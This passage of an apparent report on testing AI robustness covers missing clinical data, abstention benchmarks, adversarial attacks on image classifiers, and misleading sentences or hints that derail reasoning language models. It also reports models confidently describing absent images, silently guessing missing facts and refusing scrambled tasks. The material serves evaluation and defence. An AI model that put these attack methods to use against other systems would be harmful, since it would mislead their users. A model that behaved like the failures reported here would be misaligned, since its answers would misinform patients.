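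In one example, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination tag in the records of a regional healthcare provider in the United States. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them probably at a pharmacy or a football stadium. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share of tagged patients would rise suddenly.

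A missing tag could mean "not vaccinated" or "unknown". Zhou and colleagues prove that if the record marks which values are missing, and the gaps are completely random or depend only on fields that are always filled in, then a missingness shift is a covariate shift, so the best predictor remains the best. If a gap looks like an ordinary zero, this guarantee no longer holds, and the old predictor can do worse than one that ignores the patient's data.

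One of their constructions shows how. Here it is with simple numbers, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are independent random terms with mean 0 and variance 1:

X₁ = n₁, X₂ = −3X₁ + n₂, Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + n₃

With both measurements, the best prediction of Y is 3X₁ + X₂, and its mean squared error is 1. If the hospital stops measuring X₁ and the field shows 0, the same formula predicts X₂. Its error is then 3X₁ + n₃, so the mean squared error rises to 9 + 1 = 10. Predicting the average outcome for every patient would give a mean squared error of only 2, because the two effects of X₁ on Y cancel out, leaving Y = n₂ + n₃, which has a variance of 2. The best prediction from X₂ alone is 0.1X₂, with a mean squared error of 1.9.

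So the error rose by 9, and only 0.9 of that was the price of losing X₁. The other 8.1 came from applying a formula to data that it no longer fitted. (For linear models whose values go missing completely at random, Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that needs only the share of nonzero values in each field before and after the change.)

### The loss that no system can avoid

The same split applies to a loss of accuracy. Suppose that the best possible decisions are right 90% of the time with a certain laboratory result and 70% of the time without it. If the result is missing completely at random in 20% of cases, the best achievable accuracy is

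0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

The hospital's system is right on 90% of complete records. Losing 4 points when results are missing is unavoidable, so it shows no defect in the system, and only a more reliable supply of results would help. A system that fell to 83% would have lost 7 points, 3 of them avoidable.

In general, the unavoidable loss in accuracy is the share of cases missing the value, multiplied by the difference between the best accuracy possible with the value and the best possible without it. If that difference is 20 points and the tolerance is 5, even the best possible system fails once more than a quarter of the results are missing, so the hospital would gain nothing by looking for another supplier.

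The 70% is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody can observe the best achievable accuracy. The hospital can train a new model on records without the result, and ask experienced clinicians to decide without it. The higher of the two accuracies is a lower bound on what is achievable. Li and colleagues' retraining check for distorted images uses the same idea. If a later model reaches 75%, the unavoidable loss is at most 3 points, so at least one of the 4 points originally counted as unavoidable was avoidable.

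The calculation also assumes that the gaps are random. If the result is missing mainly for patients whose diagnosis depends on it, the best accuracy without it might be 50% for those patients, and the unavoidable loss would be 8 points. If it is missing for patients whose condition is obvious anyway, the loss might be close to zero.

A test should report performance for each pattern (combination of missing fields), because a single total may not show which losses were avoidable. The table shows a hypothetical network fault that affects 600 of the hospital's 2,000 test records. Before the fault, the system was right on 90% of the records in every group.

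| Missing fields | Cases | Accuracy with the gaps | Loss (points) | Unavoidable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory result | 300 | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| Weight | 200 | 75% | 15 | 1 |
| Both | 100 | 68% | 22 | 22 |
| All records | 2,000 | 84.4% | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The largest losses are the ones the developers can do nothing about. The defect is in how the system handles a missing weight, which accounts for the whole avoidable loss of 1.4 points, and fixing it would bring the system back within the tolerance of 5. (Small groups give uncertain percentages, which the statistical test has to take into account.)

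This comparison works because the tester made the gaps and knows how the system decided the same cases without them. Naturally incomplete records have no such baseline. Patients with few laboratory results are often healthier and easier to judge, so a system may be more accurate on incomplete records than on complete ones.

### Filling the gap or marking it

The simplest way to handle a missing value is imputation, which replaces it with an estimate. Mean imputation inserts the average from the training data. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other fields. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values and combines the results.

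In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform when whole columns disappear after training, as when a sensor breaks. They used 12 datasets and replaced each missing number with the column's mean in the training data and each missing category with the column's most frequent one. On the four datasets with a yes-or-no answer, losing 20% of the columns lowered the accuracy of LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees, by 6.5% on average, compared with 0.9% for NODE, a neural network. The loss grew roughly in line with the missing columns' correlation with the answer.

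With all columns missing, LightGBM's accuracy fell by 35.3% and NODE's by 17.9%. Every record is then identical, so a model has no information to distinguish cases and must give them all the same answer. NODE's accuracy fell less either because its constant answer happened to be the more common label or because it had less accuracy to lose. The highest severity level is therefore useless for comparing the two models.

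Imputation fails when the estimates no longer fit the patients whose values are missing. A regression that estimates lactate from other fields is fitted to patients who had the test. If doctors tested only the patients who worried them, its estimates for everyone else will be too high. If the laboratory then starts testing everyone on arrival, the missing results will belong to a different group of patients.

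The method used to handle missing data can also distort the test. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for building a model and 100,000 for checking it, and allowed the missingness mechanism to differ between the two groups. If the model in use would fill gaps by mean imputation, checking it with any other method, including leaving out incomplete records, gave a biased estimate of its performance. When a model was meant for use on complete records only, but the gaps in the test data depended on the missing values themselves, every method gave a biased estimate. Refitting the imputation on the new data reduced the bias when the mechanism changed, but did not remove it.

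The hospital should therefore test the whole procedure exactly as it will run on the wards, including the step that fills in missing values. With multiple imputation, the tested procedure can easily differ from the one used in practice. Done properly, multiple imputation uses each patient's outcome to estimate the missing values, but nobody knows the outcome when the real decision is made.

Developers can add a missingness indicator, an extra field that records whether a value is absent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that indicators generally worked better than other strategies for predicting bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes placed in a large vein). Critically ill patients get more tests, so a missing result suggests that a patient is less ill.

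A missing value is informative only as long as people keep behaving in the same way. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients need urgent review, and that doctors order a lactate test for 500 patients, including 280 of those 300. Of the 500 patients without a result, only 20 (4%) are urgent, so the system learns to treat a missing lactate result as a sign of low risk. If the connection to the laboratory then fails, all 1,000 patients lack a result, 30% of them are urgent, and the system underestimates the risk for the patients the doctors were worried about. The guarantee from Zhou and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the gaps used to depend on the doctors' suspicion, which is not a field in the record. In the terms used earlier, this is a concept shift. The bloodstream-infection study gives a milder example. If managers require nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a missing tick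 stops being informative.

(Deleting values by lot is a better test here than it first seems. If the original gaps were informative, random deletions are themselves a missingness shift, and they reveal whether the system has come to rely on the old pattern.)

Some models accept missing values without preparation. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, treats "missing" as a separate category, so it can learn the same reassuring but fragile rule as a missingness indicator. *ITU-DESC* avoided this feature in its main analysis because, although it can improve measured performance, gains that depend on one cohort's testing habits might not carry over to clinics with different procedures.

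Another approach is to fit a separate model for each pattern of missing fields. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), this gives the right probabilities whatever mechanism causes the data to be missing, if each model has the correct form. But the mechanism has to stay the same, and each pattern needs enough patients. Twenty fields that can each be missing make 1,048,576 patterns, and most hospitals will have no patients for most of them. A network failure may produce a pattern that has no model.

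Developers can also prepare a model for missing data by masking, or hiding, values at varying rates during training. *SHIFT* (2026) used this method on a model that predicts survival from genetic data, then tested it on lung-cancer patients from another source who lacked some of the measurements. It scored the model by the concordance index, the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by survival, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The average was 0.54 with masking and 0.51 without it, with a spread of 0.03 to 0.04 between runs. The direction of the difference is encouraging, but both versions scored close to guessing.

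### Abstaining

When too much data is missing, it may be best for the system to leave the case to a person. The hospital has to decide in advance how to score these abstentions. If the system abstains on the 400 cases without a laboratory result and gets 1,440 of the other 1,600 right, its accuracy is 90% on the cases it decides. If abstentions count as errors, its accuracy is 72%, a loss of 18 points. A fair report gives both the accuracy on decided cases and the share of cases decided. Abstention can also fail under a shift, because a network failure that empties half the records sends half the patients back to clinicians who are already busy dealing with the failure.

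Not every gap calls for abstention. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's risk factors, to separate gaps that could change the conclusion from those that couldn't. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 means high risk. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so she is at high risk whether or not she has diabetes. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure and no other known risk factor has only 1 point, so the missing diabetes status determines whether the patient is classed as high risk.

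Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T the threshold. The decision is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and otherwise the right answer is "unable to determine". Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases for 16 scores and gave them to eight language models, using only the scores that a model could explain correctly. With complete information and a plain prompt, the models were right on 93% to 100% of cases. When the missing items left the decision open, they were right on between 11% (GPT-5.2) and 64% (Llama 4 Maverick). In 102 of the 125 errors that a physician classified, the model had silently imputed a plausible value and based its decision on it.

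A more cautious prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and for "unable to determine" when in doubt, raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy to 86% on the open cases. But its accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on cases that were settled despite the gap. Watanabe and colleagues also report that the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro from 43% to 67% on the open cases, and that the model still got every settled case right. This result contradicts their conclusion that fewer premature judgements inevitably mean more unnecessary abstentions.

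The best-known test of abstention, *AbstentionBench*, covers a much wider field. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 language models on them. In one question, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but is not told the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took existing problems, deleted everything before the final question, and kept the originals as answerable controls. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, points out that this pairing prevents a model from scoring well by abstaining on everything.

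On MediQ, the medical dataset, the models hardly ever abstained when they should have. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics, where the training had made them more accurate. Their written reasoning often mentioned a doubt that was absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to express this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards definite answers is the cause. That seems plausible, and the effect may be reversible, judging by the title of a 2026 paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. A prompt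 that described when not to answer also helped.

Newer models still have the problem, though it takes different forms. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. Abstentions rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore not evidence by itself that a model has detected the missing answer, so the tester has to compare it with the rate on answerable ones.

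The amount of other material in the record also affects whether models abstain when a fact is missing. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record did not contain. Given only the last visit, the models abstained on 88% to 99% of the questions. Given the full record, every model abstained less often, and the range fell to 70% to 91%. A suite that tests gaps only in short records would not detect this drop.

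Free-text answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and counted how often four models still gave a confident, definitive answer. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% when it judged its own answers and 30% when models from three other companies judged them. On a sample of 50 answers from all four models, the AI judges accepted 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. Afrasyab also checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 could still be answered, so a confident answer to those was not a mistake. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason to have clinicians check both the deletions and the AI judge's ratings.

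### Accuracy without the evidence

A small loss in performance after inputs are deleted can be a bad sign, just as a large one can. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports stress tests of leading models on medical benchmarks, including tasks that combine text and images. Even with key inputs removed, the models could guess the right answer, and they produced convincing but flawed reasoning. Accuracy is a misleading score for such a test because it rewards guessing. Suppose a question has five options and can't be answered properly without a scan. If the scan is removed, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time and a model that declines to answer is never right. Ranking by accuracy would put the second model last, even though a careful doctor would also decline to answer.

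In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer. On a separate set of questions with no image attached, the models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose skin photographs, electrocardiograms and scans that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than not, including melanoma and heart attacks. In a clinic, a failed upload could lead to a false diagnosis, with nothing in the answer to show that the image was missing.

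Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it had no access to the X-rays, it must have learned regularities in how people wrote the questions and answers, and those won't help with a real patient.

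If the hospital's estimate is correct, no system can be right on more than 70% of records without the laboratory result. Suppose its system still reaches 85% after the hospital deletes the result from every record. The loss of 5 points is within the tolerance, but the score is above the estimated maximum. The estimate may have been too low because the other fields contain more information than the clinicians realised, which would be good news. The deletion may also have missed a doctor's letter in the same record that quotes the result. Or the system may rely on a shortcut, such as the name of the ward, that happens to predict the right answer in these records.

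To narrow this down, the hospital can search the letters for the deleted value. It can also replace the result with another patient's instead of deleting it, choosing pairs for whom the swap should change the decision. If the decisions hardly ever change, the system isn't using the result. Asadi and colleagues similarly suggest that if a model's answers have much the same distribution with and without an image, the model isn't basing them on the image.

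But the tester first has to make sure that the deleted information was necessary. Afrasyab removed the patient's description from questions in two medical exams and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models picked a medical answer instead in 10% to 20% of cases on MedQA and 86% to 92% on MedMCQA. The MedMCQA questions are short and often answerable without any description of a patient, so the high rate is not in itself alarming.

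## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the system decide wrongly, whereas the perturbations described so far come from faults and habits. Spam filters were early targets. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one machine-learning filter to find words that would get a spam email past another.

Unlike a fault, an adversary can choose a different change for each case. Suppose three changes to the hospital's records each make 80 right decisions wrong and fix no wrong ones, and no patient's decision is affected by more than one change. Each change alone lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the system passes with a tolerance of 5. An adversary who can pick the most damaging change for each patient causes 240 errors, which lowers accuracy by 12 points.

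### Worst-case performance and attack size

Worst-case performance is the accuracy that remains when an adversary may change every input in the most damaging way within a limit. That limit is the attack size, ρ. For a classifier f and test cases that each consist of an input x and a right answer y,

worst-case accuracy(ρ) = share of cases where f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ρ of x

and the system passes if accuracy(clean) − worst-case accuracy(ρ) ≤ ε. Leaving the input alone counts as one of the permitted changes, so a case that the system gets wrong in the clean condition stays wrong. Gains therefore cannot cancel losses, as they can in the basic test.

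Many papers write ε for the attack size, but this report uses ρ to avoid confusion with the tolerance, ε. For example, a test of an image classifier might limit changes to the image to ρ = 8/255 and allow a performance loss of ε = 5 points.

The 8/255 refers to colour values, which run from 0 to 255 in each pixel. The adversary may move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which people hardly notice. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it restricts the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an adversary can make large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many.

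### Why random noise does not bound the worst case

It is tempting to estimate the worst case by adding random noise of size ρ many times and recording the worst result. A linear score shows why this fails. Let

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

where every weight w is +1 or −1, and let the adversary change each of the 10,000 features by 0.01. If the adversary raises the features with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the score the same way, and it moves by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the score typically moves by about 1.

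Suppose that a case lies 20 above the threshold for a decision. An adversary can reverse the decision by changing each feature by slightly more than 0.002. Random noise five times as large would have to produce a shift of 20 standard deviations to do the same. The probability of that is below 1 in 10⁸⁶, so no practical number of noise tests is likely to reveal the weakness.

Changing every feature by ρ, with signs chosen to push a linear score in one direction, moves the score by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. Random signs typically move it by ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are equal, the chosen change is larger in its effect by a factor of the square root of the number of features. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small changes, and an ordinary photograph contains more than 100,000 colour values, so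 the factor may be large for image classifiers too.

### Searching for damaging changes

With a neural network the most damaging change is not obvious from the weights, so testers search for it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient, which tells the tester how a small change to each pixel would affect a measure of the network's error. The search starts from a random point within the limit and repeats two steps:

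1. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error.
2. Pull back any value that has moved further than ρ from the original.

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the image at any point in the search. If the attack fails, the image may be safe, or the search may have been poor, for instance because the steps were too large or too small. The defence may also have masked the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An adversary can still push values across a rounding boundary by trying out changes without using the gradient.

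*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks of other kinds and needs no tuning by the user. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10%.

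The choice of attack still matters for newer models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for both PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with ρ at 4/255. Eleven of the classifiers were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. A 6-point gap exceeds the hospital's entire tolerance. The choice of attack can also change the ranking. One network was 2.4 points ahead of another under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack, though 0.7 points is only seven images.

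AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up because testers so often overestimated robustness. But a defence can be overfitted to AutoAttack too, so the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against one specific defence. The leaderboard is meant to show the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each defence. In their paper, *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

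*Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automating adversarial robustness tests, includes a masked-gradient detector that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to have masked gradients. It also compares results under different measures of attack size, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between them across ten models. A model that withstands ℓ∞ attacks may therefore be much weaker against ℓ2 attacks.

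### Bounds from the other side

An attack can only lower the estimate of worst-case accuracy, so its result is an upper bound. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change to a particular input within ρ alters the decision.

One simple way to do this is to calculate with intervals. If a feature is 0.50 and ρ is 0.01, the verifier treats the feature as anything from 0.49 to 0.51 and works out the range of possible scores. In the linear example, a score of 120 could become anything from 20 to 220. If the threshold is 0, the decision is proved safe because the whole range is above it.

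As the verifier passes the intervals through many layers, they tend to become too wide. Suppose two internal units both equal x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the units as independent concludes that it could be anything from −2ρ to 2ρ. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the network is vulnerable, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that it is safe. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take impractically long on large networks.

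The two bounds can leave a test undecided. The hospital's system is right on 1,800 of 2,000 cases in the clean condition and needs 1,700 to pass. Suppose that attacks reverse 60 of the right decisions and a verifier proves 1,650 safe. Worst-case accuracy then lies between 82.5% and 87%, and the pass mark of 85% falls in between. To settle the matter, somebody has to break 41 more cases or prove 50 more. (One part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards deals with formal methods of this kind.)

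### What robust image classifiers achieve, and what it costs

The most robust models come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 186 such models on RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026, with accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of very small images in 10 and 100 classes.

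| Test set and attack size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Loss (points) | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ρ = 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 18.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ρ = 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 8.2 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ρ = 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ρ = 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 16.7 | 91.0 |

None of these models would pass with a tolerance of 5 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so today's models may do better.

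The last column shows that robust models are also less accurate on clean images, which the loss of performance does not measure. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary one. This gap overstates the effect of robustness, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design. On ImageNet, where all 30 models had an exact match, the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. In the other categories the average gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but about 60% of the matches were only approximate. Two of the 186 robust models were slightly more accurate than their match.

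Whether the robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unattacked images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and that an adversary attacks a share q of the images. With the figures in the first row of the table, the ordinary model is then right on 99.5 × (1 − q) per cent of the images and the robust one on 93.6 − 18.3q per cent. The robust model is better only if q is above about 7 per cent. An owner who cares much more about attacked cases than about ordinary ones would switch to the robust model at a lower q, and adversaries may attack more once they learn that attacks work.

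### Sentences that mislead language models

Adversaries usually attack text by adding words, because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 3%. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It used GPT-4o to propose additions to mathematics problems, up to 20 times per problem, until a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems. Of those altered problems, 114 also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. When people checked the successful attacks on R1, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and in about a fifth of those R1 had not made a mistake, so roughly half of the apparent successes were real.

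From the remaining attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that can follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

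Much of the reported tripling could come from extra attempts. A problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which is a reasonable worst-case measure but gives the model three chances to fail. R1's answers vary from run to run. If it errs at random on 1.5% of attempts, it would fail at least once in three independent attempts at the unaltered problem 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. The true figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on hard problems. On its own, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate. The sentence about cats did not change it, although the paper's abstract says this sentence more than doubles the chance of an error.

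Even at face value, R1 lost 3 points and would pass with a tolerance of 5. A tripled error rate sounds worse than it is when errors are rare. (The sentences also made answers longer: R1's were more than twice their original length in 16% of cases, which matters if the system has a time limit.)

One example suggests how the numerical hint works. R1 correctly calculated the side of a triangle as 61. With the hint added, its reasoning ran into contradictions, cited the problem's suggested answer of around 175, and ended with 175.

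*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) places either a few tokens (words or parts of words) found by search or five random tokens before each mathematics problem. The random tokens serve as a control to separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding any tokens.

Misleading hints work on newer models too. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for mathematics problems and rewarded it by how far each hint lowered the solving model's success rate. The hints typically begin with a valid step and then add a false one, such as inferring from two equal areas that a whole figure is symmetrical. One such hint per problem lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. On one set of olympiad-level problems, Gemini's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points. The small model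 was not trained against either of them, so a search aimed at them directly would probably lower their accuracy further.

The same work shows why testers should freeze the search procedure rather than the hints. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model against a fixed set of hints that the model had written beforehand, the hints soon became less effective. They lowered its performance by more than 5 points in 8.7% of training steps in the first half of training and 3.9% in the second. When the hint-writer kept learning, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. Training against these changing hints also improved the models' performance on unaltered problems by 7 to 10 points, about twice the gain from ordinary training on the same budget. Adversarial training therefore does not always cause the loss of clean accuracy seen in image classifiers.

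Results for fixed additions are less consistent. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when mathematics problems contained distracting statements, and statements about people or things related to the question did the most harm. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by between −2.1 and +0.3 points. As its title suggests, a steady average can hide individual answers that flip. An adversary would add the text only where it turns a right answer wrong, so the worst-case loss would be larger than the average loss.

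*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) tests models on scrambled text. It rewrites competition problems in 13 ways, such as running the letters back and forth across a grid, and tells the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8%. But on one set of problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran along the columns, so an adversary would use the columns. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, and a hospital would score those refusals as abstentions.

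The largest losses come from questions that contain a false claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that leading chatbots answered more than 90% of well-formed questions about recent news correctly. On questions written to mislead them, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 19%. Guessing among the six options would give 17%. Some of this loss may occur because the task is harder, since it requires detecting the error as well as recalling the news.

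### When to demand worst-case performance

Worst-case testing makes sense when somebody gains from an error and can influence the input. Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers meet both conditions. They can try again after every failure and will reuse any change that works, so it does not matter how rarely that change would occur by chance.

Even a hospital may face adversarial inputs, because a clinic that wants its patients seen sooner could learn which phrases in a referral letter get them flagged as urgent. The clinic can edit its letters but not the hospital's laboratory results, so a sensible attack size would allow any truthful rewording of the letter and no change to the laboratory values.

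If nobody gains from an error, the case for worst-case testing is much weaker. Rounding errors in 10,000 measurements will not all push the decision the same way by chance, and adversarial training against that case could make the system worse for ordinary patients. Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that real faults are often not independent. A badly calibrated monitor shifts all its readings in the same direction, and if the weights on those readings share a sign, the shifts add up just as an adversary's would. This is a good reason to test for a badly calibrated monitor, but a poor one to demand robustness to every combination of small changes, since almost none of those combinations will ever come from a monitor.

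Another argument for a worst-case guarantee is that it covers faults nobody has thought of, as long as they are smaller than ρ. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can change many colour values by far more than 8 steps, so a guarantee at 8/255 doesn't cover it.

Critics also doubt that the usual tests represent real adversaries. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, and an adversary who knew about one would. Testers can settle this for a given system by attacking the classifier and the detector together, and counting an attack as successful only if it gets past both.

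A more basic objection is that adversaries have no reason to keep their changes small. The AI researcher Nick Frosst has pointed out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. Likewise, a spammer doesn't care how many words an email gains as long as people still click on the link. This objection applies to measuring attack size in pixels or words, not to worst-case testing itself. The limit on an attack should depend on what an adversary can change while still getting what they want.

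Where both kinds of input occur, the hospital can test them separately by searching for damaging wordings in the letters and measuring error rates for the weights and laboratory values. It should publish the result with the attack size, the search method and the number of attempts per case, since a longer search may find more errors. The tolerance for lost performance is harder to set for the letters, because nobody knows how many clinics will try such wordings.

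## Changes of context

A context change alters the wording, format, site, population, tools or surroundings of a decision task but leaves the task itself the same. For example, a clinic may switch to a new template for its referral letters, so that a hospital's urgent-review system receives letters in an unfamiliar form. The system would also receive unfamiliar letters if a clinic reworded them to make its patients jump the queue, but that clinic would be an adversary. Nobody picks context changes for the damage they do, so testers usually measure the average loss of performance rather than the worst case.

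Keeping the task the same is harder when the context changes than when a photograph is slightly blurred, because a reworded letter may have a slightly different meaning and a second hospital may have sicker patients.

### What has to stay constant

| Context change | Example at the hospital | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | Letters arrive as bullet points instead of paragraphs | Every fact that bears on the decision, and how sure the writer is of it |
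| Irrelevant detail | A letter mentions the patient's holiday | The right decision, even for a reader who takes the detail seriously |
| New site or population | A second hospital adopts the system | The meaning of "urgent", the way clinicians label cases, and the mix of cases (or a correction for it) |
| Changed tools or interfaces | The laboratory database renames its fields | The information and the actions that the tools offer |
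| Change during a task | A blood result arrives while the system is working on the case | The goal, and at least one way of still reaching it |

These conditions are easy to break by accident. "The pain started on Monday" and "I think the pain started on Monday" differ in certainty, and a doctor might treat them differently. A holiday is irrelevant to most diagnoses, but it matters if the patient has a fever and went somewhere with malaria. Renaming a database field removes no information, but if the new database also returns only the ten latest results, some of the lost performance may be unavoidable.

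A change of format can also remove facts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of clinical case descriptions with altered gender, style and format, warns that some forms of text may hide or play down clinical information. It compares the treatment choices of language models with those of clinicians under the same alterations. This is a useful control because if clinicians also change their choices after a rewrite, the rewrite probably changed more than the style.

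At a new site, the mix of cases can lower accuracy by itself. Suppose that half of the hospital's test cases are simple and half are complex, and that the system is right on 98% of the simple ones and 82% of the complex ones, which makes 90% overall. At a second hospital, 80% of the cases are complex. Even if the system handles each kind as well as before, its accuracy there is

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%

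If the measured accuracy is 82%, the second hospital has lost 8 points, but only 3.2 of them come from worse decisions on comparable cases. Its patients suffer from all 8. (Some clinical systems have failed at new sites for reasons that go well beyond the mix of cases.)

### Spelling and tone in patients' messages

People often write to doctors in a hurry, with typos and stray spaces, and their tone ranges from frightened to casual. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made realistic changes of this kind to clinical texts and recorded whether language models then gave different treatment advice. They also compared the effects on male and female patients.

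The advice changed, and was more likely to change for women. According to MIT News, a higher percentage of women were told not to seek medical care when human doctors thought they should. The study appeared in June 2025, so its models are several generations old and the size of the effect today is uncertain. But the study points to two weaknesses in the hospital's test that don't depend on the model.

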